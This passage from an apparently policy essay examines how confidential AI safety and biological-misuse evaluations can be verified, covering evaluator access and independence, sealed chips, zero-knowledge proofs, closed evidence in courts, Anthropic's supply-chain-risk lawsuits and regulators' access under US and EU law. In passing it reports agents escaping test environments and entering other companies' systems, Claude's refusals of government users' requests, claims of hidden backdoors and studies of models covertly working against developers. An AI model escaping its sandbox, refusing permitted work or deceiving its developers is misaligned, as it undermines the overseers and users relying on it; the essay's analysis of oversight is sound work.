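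Deeper access brings new risks. An evaluator who trains a model on dangerous biology to find its limits makes it more dangerous, and leaked training data or details of weak points in the safeguards would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and work on the developer's premises or servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading developers. For biology, this seems right only if the retrained model never leaves the developer's machines. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3-style access to the internals of a model with private weights.

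### Should the reviewer publish evidence or only a verdict?

Other scientists can do little with a verdict alone, even an honest one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises this problem about her own field, research on the risk that people lose control of AI. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

She argues that developers' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is too early to audit them. She thinks outside investigators should instead work like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements.

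Cotra expects more detailed public documents to help in several ways. Competing companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from such documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward, so more detail would let them copy what works. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one biased in its favor.

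She admits that investigators have to leave out trade secrets and don't have time to prepare everything for publication. METR's own report on the July attack on Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. With biological evidence, an investigator would also have to leave out anything that could help an attacker, which would reduce each of the benefits she describes by a different amount.

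Companies would no longer be able to share dangerous details with each other by publishing them. Cotra notes that companies have found it very difficult to share information privately, but that is the only acceptable way to share a hazardous method. Outside scientists would lose less. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card could criticise the small number of experts and the unequal resources in one test because Anthropic had published enough about both, and none of that information was dangerous.

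Readers' ability to judge the evaluators would suffer most. If a biologist reviewing the secret scenarios writes only that they were realistic, readers can't tell whether the review was careful. Several reviewers could read the same scenarios without conferring and publish separate ratings. A second team could also repeat the analysis on the confidential data, as an outside institute did for the Six Cities study of air pollution. Reviewers can still make their disagreements public, as the American board that reviewed the bird flu papers did when it published its 12 to 6 vote and the reasons on both sides.

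A weaker form of Cotra's rule therefore still makes sense for misuse findings. The reviewer would publish everything that doesn't help an attacker, describe in general terms what was left out, and say whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Who pays, who chooses and who approves the text

A reviewer's independence matters more when the published evidence is weaker. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, saying that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". No law required outside evaluations when he spoke, so an evaluator who disliked a company's terms could only refuse the work.

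In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It conceded in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

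On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses, and NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. If that business is significant, Accenture does not meet the researchers' standard for independence.

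METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of links to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator with no links to the industry might not know enough to do the work, so disclosure like METR's is probably more realistic than complete separation.

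The company normally picks its own reviewer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, could choose one instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust could ask for an outside review of the August risk report but had not, and thought it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would be less beholden to the managers who wrote the report.

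Control over the text has changed most. In 2025, a confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026, Anthropic could block publication of the whole review. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it never appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic trains its models.

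The terms for METR's embedded team, announced in October, are better. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that, to limit leaks, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

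The team may not see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. METR therefore presumably could not check Anthropic's account of the scientists it blocked in September, because that evidence is in customers' conversations. A reviewer would need different permissions to check evidence of real misuse.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it shows evaluators information that it withholds from the public because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

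OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

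Apollo's terms allow it to publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

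None of the four assignments is a review of OpenAI's biological findings. So far, the companies have given more access to people studying what models might do on their own initiative than to people checking claims about what customers might do with them.

### Sealed hardware

Some of the facts a reviewer attests to are routine, such as that a developer ran a certain test on a certain model and got a certain score. A computer chip could confirm these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how countries could test each other's models this way, using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that the computer's owner can't look into or alter.

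Suppose SecureBio has written dangerous biology questions that a developer shouldn't see, and the developer has a model whose weights SecureBio shouldn't see. They agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only the score. Each side encrypts its secret so that only the chip's sealed area can decrypt it. Before the test starts, the chip hashes the program, the questions and the model. It signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and afterwards attaches them to the score. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

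If the developer also lets the same kind of chip report on the model it sells, outsiders can compare the two hashes to see whether the company tested what it sold, a check Volkswagen's customers did not have. The hash has to cover more than the weights, because models with the same weights can behave differently. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, have the same weights but refuse different questions.

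Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the reports. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, which matters more for a treaty than for a company's claim about its own test. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools still require all the parties to be online at the same time and must become less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

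### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to do a similar job, so nobody has to trust a chip. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, which look the same to a colour-blind man. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

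*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies this idea to arms control. An inspector wants to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country that owns it can't reveal the design. So the inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

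The inspector fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. Recording how many get through at each point would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count beforehand. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agreed total is 1,000 and the template lets about 300 neutrons through at one point and 450 at another. The owner loads the first detector with 700 and the second with 550. A real warhead then gives about 1,000 everywhere, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake that lets 500 through at the first point gives about 1,200 there.

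The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use with the template and which with the object. A cheating owner would have to load one set to match the template and the other to match the fake, and the inspector would pair them the wrong way round half the time. If they repeat the process with fresh detectors, the chance of the cheating going undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32.

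An AI developer could in principle do something similar with a calculation. It would publish a hash of the model and of the secret questions, then a mathematical proof that the model's answers to those questions earn the stated score. The obstacle is the amount of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A test as long as the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions and 32 attempts at each, would need 10,304 such proofs, which would take one machine up to about 107 days at that speed. Better methods and more machines would shorten this, and a tester could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, but leading models are presumably much larger than that one. Charnock and colleagues also expect that privacy-preserving tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before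 evaluators can use them widely.

Neither method would show that the test was a good one. A sealed chip would accurately report a score even if the model had been badly prompted. A developer could also run the test ten times and publish the result it liked best, unless the agreed program counted the attempts. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is so new that many important properties of AI systems may be impossible to establish even if the technical problems are solved.

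The warhead protocol works because inspectors can find a genuine warhead to use as the template. Biology has no such template, because nobody has a model that is known to have helped a novice make a weapon. Even a perfect proof that a model scored below one of OpenAI's thresholds for Critical biological ability would not show whether the threshold is set correctly, so someone who knows biology would still have to read the test questions.

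## How do courts weigh evidence that one side may not see?

METR and SecureBio see only what a company agrees to show them. A court can order a company, and to some extent a government, to hand over evidence, and can penalise a refusal. Judges have also long dealt with closed evidence, which a court sees but one of the parties does not. They handle it in several ways, and these differ mainly in which side the secrecy puts at a disadvantage.

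### Five procedures

| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | What the excluded party gets | Can it decide the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The other side's lawyers and experts, sometimes not the client | A full challenge by its own side, though its lawyers may be unable to ask the client about the evidence | Yes |
| Private inspection | The judge alone | An independent check on whether secrecy is justified, but no chance to answer | Usually not, though some statutes allow it |
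| Substitutes under the US Classified Information Procedures Act | The judge, and sometimes defence lawyers with security clearance | An edited document, a summary, or an admission of the facts the document would prove | Only the substitute can |
| US state secrets privilege | Often nobody outside the government | Nothing | No, the evidence leaves the case |
| UK closed hearing | The judge, the government's lawyers and a special advocate | A security-cleared lawyer who argues for the party but, after seeing the evidence, generally cannot discuss it with them | Yes |

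A protective order would suit most disputes over a developer's tests, because a virologist working for the other side can read dangerous test questions in a locked room without spreading them. Under such orders, the other side can also get material that developers withhold even from the reviewers they choose. METR's team inside Anthropic is not allowed to see customer data, but in November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the newspapers and authors suing it over copyright.

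Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 because defendants in criminal cases could threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Under the Act, a judge can accept a substitute for a secret document if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can exclude a witness, decide the point against the government or dismiss the charge. Withholding evidence can therefore weaken the government's own case. Under the state secrets privilege, it instead hurts whoever needs the evidence, usually a person suing the government. In a closed hearing, someone can lose because of evidence they never saw.

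### The accident report in *Reynolds*

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would harm national security. The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report privately, and when the government refused, he ruled for the widows.

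The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges must decide for themselves whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not insist on reading a document when the circumstances show that danger. The justices upheld the privilege without reading the report. They gave some weight to the government's offer to let the widows question the surviving crew. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded them.

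The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It showed that the aircraft lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires, and that the crew had made mistakes. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court alleging fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005. The court thought the Air Force could honestly have meant that details of the B-29 itself were sensitive. Even if that is right, a judge who had read the report could have asked whether the widows might at least have the passages on maintenance.

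### The hydrogen bomb article

Reading secret evidence does not always help a judge much. In 1979 the US government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government argued that the law protected the information however he had arrived at it. It filed part of its evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers needed a security clearance to read that part and could not discuss it with their clients.

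In *United States v. Progressive*, scientists gave evidence for both sides. Judge Warren did not think the article would let just anyone build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would seriously restrict free speech, but wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear war.

Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article. A researcher working on the magazine's side had also found a report with similar information on the open shelves of a government library, where officials had put it by mistake.

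Warren's reasoning resembles Lewis and colleagues' advice to plan for the worst plausible case. The danger he feared was real, since the article got the main idea of the bomb right. The weak part of the government's case was its claim that the idea was still secret, which outsiders could test without seeing the closed evidence. Someone who challenges a developer's secrecy in court could likewise show what is already in print or what other models already output.

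### Closed hearings in Britain

English judges used to handle secret documents much as American judges do under the state secrets privilege, by removing them from the case for both sides. Then Bisher Al Rawi and other former Guantánamo detainees sued the British security services, alleging complicity in their detention and mistreatment. The services wanted the judge to consider their secret evidence while the men and their lawyers were out of the room.

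In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not use evidence hidden from one side to decide an ordinary claim for damages unless Parliament gave them that power. The claims had already settled, but the court decided the point anyway. Lord Kerr rejected the argument that a judge who sees more evidence is more likely to be right, writing that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

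Parliament created the power in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Ministers argued that the security services had been settling claims they might have won, because they could not use their best evidence in open court. Most special advocates at the time had opposed the plan, telling the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. Their opinion deserves considerable weight because they had done the job. A special advocate can point out a contradiction in the closed evidence, but may miss an innocent explanation that only the client knows.

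In 2009 the Treasury cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme, and the trial judge upheld the ban in a ruling that was partly secret. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Treasury said the justices might need to read the secret part. A majority agreed, with some reluctance, to hold a closed hearing. Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that there had been no point, because nothing in the secret part could have affected their reasoning. A majority overturned the ban, finding that the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

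In both *Reynolds* and *Bank Mellat*, officials who had seen the evidence made it sound more important than it was. The public learns what secret evidence contained in only a few cases, so these two don't show that it is usually trivial. But a court should be wary when officials say it would agree with them if it could see the evidence.

### The least a person must be told

The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for what detainees must be told in *A v United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001, Britain had detained foreign nationals without charge as suspected terrorists, and special advocates represented them in closed hearings. The court ruled that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. Four detainees won on this point. Two of them had seen evidence that they had raised money, but not the evidence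 connecting the money to terrorism. Others lost because the open allegations against them were specific enough to answer.

*Kadi II* (2013) applied a similar idea to sanctions. The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know the reasons, and that judges must check whether at least one of them was specific and had a solid factual basis. If security prevents officials from showing him the evidence, judges may consider a summary instead, but they must also ask how far the secrecy reduces the weight of the evidence. Kadi won because one of the reasons for listing him was too vague and officials had not backed up the others after he answered them.

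That last requirement fits withheld AI findings well. Closed evidence can still count, but it should count for less if the person best placed to find mistakes in it has not seen it.

American law guarantees less. Before the government labels an organisation a security risk, it must normally disclose the unclassified material it relies on and let the organisation reply in writing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two suits against the Defense Department. The government can skip these steps if it shows a particular need for urgency. The rule doesn't guarantee even an outline of the classified material. A federal appeals court went further in *Al Haramain* (2012) and held that the Treasury should have considered giving an Islamic charity an unclassified summary or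 letting a lawyer with clearance read the classified evidence.

### Would an unpublished evaluation count as expert evidence?

A developer's private test would face an obstacle in court even if it contained no dangerous details. In American federal courts, a judge must first decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the evidence must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied properly.

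The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned unpublished work. Two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, and their experts had reanalysed published studies without publishing the results. The Supreme Court said that judges should ask whether a method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the field generally accepts it, but that publication is not essential. The families still lost when the case returned to the appeals court. The judges wrote that they had only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability, which were not enough. They also thought that research done before a lawsuit is more credible than research done for one.

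Suppose people injured in an attack sue a developer, and the developer offers an unpublished evaluation to show that its model could not have helped the attacker. The company ran the evaluation before anyone sued, which is an advantage. If the evaluation was a benchmark, it would also do fairly well on *testing*, because the victims' expert could rerun it with the same questions and the same version of the model. If it relied on a panel of three chemists to rate the model's advice, it would be much harder to repeat. The evaluation lacks *peer review*, although a report by an outside evaluator who had seen the data would partly make up for that.

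The *error rate* is the hardest to supply. If testers try 100 times to get a dangerous answer from a model and fail every time, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would produce 100 failures in a row roughly one time in 20. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. This calculation only covers attempts like the ones the testers made. Nobody knows how often such an evaluation clears a model that would help an attacker.

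The developer couldn't rely on the evaluation in court while keeping it secret from the other side. An expert hired to testify must normally disclose the facts and data behind the opinion, and a protective order would address the hazard of sharing them. A judge should probably admit a well-documented benchmark result as evidence that the model got the score the company reports, but should often exclude the wider claim that the model could not have helped the attacker.

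The injured people would find it easier to use the same evaluation against the company, and they could demand it before trial. If the company had written that it could not rule out serious uplift, they could generally offer that as the company's own statement, without first meeting the requirements of Rule 702. The statement would be good evidence that the company knew of a possible danger but weak evidence that the model contributed to this attack, so they would also need their own expert and would face the *Daubert* questions themselves. If the company had deliberately destroyed its test records, the judge could let the jury assume that they were unfavourable. This resembles Milgrom's reasoning about silent sellers, except that a court can first establish that the records existed.

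A government that wants to rely on a classified evaluation has two routes. If it sues or prosecutes someone, its experts must satisfy Rule 702, and in a criminal case the defendant must get the evidence or an adequate substitute. Alternatively, an agency can restrict a company and leave it to challenge the decision in court. The judge reviews the agency's record of its reasons and usually asks only whether the record could support the decision. The *Daubert* questions don't formally apply, so a court might uphold a ban based on a secret test that would never reach a jury.

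### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's suits against the Defense Department tested this second route. The judges had to decide whether the government could justify calling a company's AI dangerous, whereas the suit over the government's hidden testing framework seeks records. The alleged danger was sabotage by Anthropic rather than misuse by a customer.

The Defense Department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decisions in courts in California and Washington, D.C., because the department had used two different statutes.

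The statute in the Washington case, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, requires the government to give the company the unclassified, unprivileged part of its record. Only the judges may see classified or privileged material, and "in no event shall such information be released to the petitioner." The procedures provide for no special advocate and require no summary. When the case is over, the court returns the record and every copy to the government. A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* likewise lets the government show a court classified reasons for an export control without showing them to the other side. In a challenge to controls like those on Claude Fable 5, a judge might therefore read reasons that the developer could not.

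Nothing in the public record suggests that secret evidence decided either of Anthropic's cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings in the Washington case up to 26 August, and none is marked as classified or sealed. The judges could still have received material in private. In California, the government filed its whole administrative record publicly.

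That record was thin. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three decisions it was meant to justify. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might contain hidden "backdoors", but did not explain how. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its staff that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model first. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the department had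 misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had raised its concerns beforehand.

If the memo had been classified and shown only to the judge, nobody in the room would have both seen the claim and had the technical knowledge to answer it.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges also relied on Claude's past refusals of requests from government users,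 and on a dispute about its use in a military operation abroad. They thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

The California judge had considered similar events and given them much less weight. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The record showed only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that the company had no objection. Because this evidence is public, readers can decide which court treated it more sensibly. On the factual question of whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage its model, the California judge's account is more convincing because it addresses the company's technical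 evidence in detail.

The courts also applied different definitions. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority took this to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

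The two courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. The California judge found no urgency that would excuse acting before the company could respond, while the Washington majority found it enough that the department had promptly told the company its reasons and let it contest them afterwards. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November.

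## Can a regulator act on evidence it may not publish?

In California, Anthropic could challenge the Defense Department's memo because the government had filed it publicly. A regulator that restricted a model because of a confidential biological test would have to justify the decision to people who could not read the test. New AI laws give regulators some confidential evidence of this kind, but the American laws provide much less than their confidentiality clauses suggest.

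### What the law sends to regulators

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon.

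Under SB 53, developers may redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. METR wanted much the same from Anthropic, but it also judged whether the reasons were good and whether the missing text mattered, a review that SB 53 does not assign to anyone.

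California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential reports that are exempt from public-records requests. Large developers send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Neither requirement would normally cover a misuse finding about a model on sale. An incident is critical only if it involves death, injury or some other catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer outside a test. If a trial showed that a new model helped novices grow a dangerous virus, the developer would have to publish a summary of the result but would not have to send the state anything more.

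Legislators have considered giving officials more access. California's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar right when the governor first signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then replaced much of it with language from the law California later enacted, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The redaction clause in the new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires only that developers keep the full version for five years. New York does require developers to report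 incidents sooner than California does, within 72 hours.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company can forbid notes and copies and make the auditor read on its premises, much as the flu researchers did in Geneva in 2012. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, though the Act's definitions leave unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as one.

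The state gets the redacted audit report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to receive some. The audit checks only whether the company followed its own published safety framework and the Act's reporting rules, so an auditor could truthfully certify a company that had followed a poor framework.

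The European Union's AI Office, which supervises large models within the European Commission, gets far more evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report around the time of release. The report must explain why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Reed and colleagues found neither sample questions nor a statement of what would have changed the verdict in the three company reports they graded. The public is entitled to a summary at most, and developers can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive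 commercial information.

| Law | What the public gets | What the authority gets in confidence | Who else may read the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | Nobody named |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, with faster incident reports | Nobody named |
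| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same as New York | The auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Full Model Reports, samples of test results, incident reports, answers to requests | Experts whom the Commission appoints |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to narrow the American gap. Companies would give regulators a confidential annex containing evidence about malicious insiders, including tests of how far an internal model could help with biological or cyber attacks. Regulators would therefore receive misuse findings in some detail. The proposal covers only internal use, but a developer could send the same kind of annex for a model it sells.

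### Asking the right question

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has also been able to demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. Under other articles, it can test the models itself or order corrective measures. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and public security when handling what they receive.

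The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission announced that they had gone to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026), but at first declined to name them. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them.

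On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents had been doing. The power to demand evidence therefore helps only if officials have some idea what to ask for.

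It is also unclear how early the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting its scope. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, if a developer discovered a serious biological danger during testing and shelved the model, the AI Office might never learn of the danger.

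### Glyphosate

The public has sometimes forced a regulator to show its evidence. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The same year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency used only publicly available evidence, whereas EFSA also relied on unpublished studies from the manufacturers.

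Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on chemical safety, asked EFSA for two toxicity studies behind its estimate of a safe daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other Green members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked for parts of the unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, mainly to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. It had given the MEPs tables of raw results, which it thought were enough to check its work, but withheld the sections describing the methods and discussing the findings.

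In *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*, decided in March 2019, the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release glyphosate studies. EU law presumes that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment overrides commercial interests. The judges held that such information includes studies of a pesticide's effects on living things as well as records of how much farmers spray. The EU then changed its food law so that EFSA now publishes most of the studies companies submit. The Commission still approved glyphosate for another ten years in 2023, but critics can now argue about the experiments themselves.

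A request for a developer's Model Report would be harder to win, because a chatbot's answers are not emissions and the presumption would not apply. The person asking would have to show that the public interest outweighed the developer's commercial secrets in that particular case. Even that would not get hazardous passages released, because the public-security exception in the EU's law on access to documents has no public-interest override. The glyphosate rulings are therefore a poor legal precedent for AI, but a better one for treating commercial and safety reasons separately, since the court rejected a commercial reason and the case involved no hazardous method.

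### Six Cities

An American dispute shows what can go wrong if regulators may use only public evidence. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on this result in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles in the air.

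Industry groups and members of Congress wanted the raw data. The researchers refused because they had promised participants that their medical records would stay private. They did let the Health Effects Institute, which receives its core funding from the EPA and vehicle manufacturers, organise an independent check. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa audited the records, repeated the calculations and tried other methods. In 2000 the team reported a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants. Correcting it raised the figure from 26% to 28%. The team also found that the effect was stronger among people with less education.

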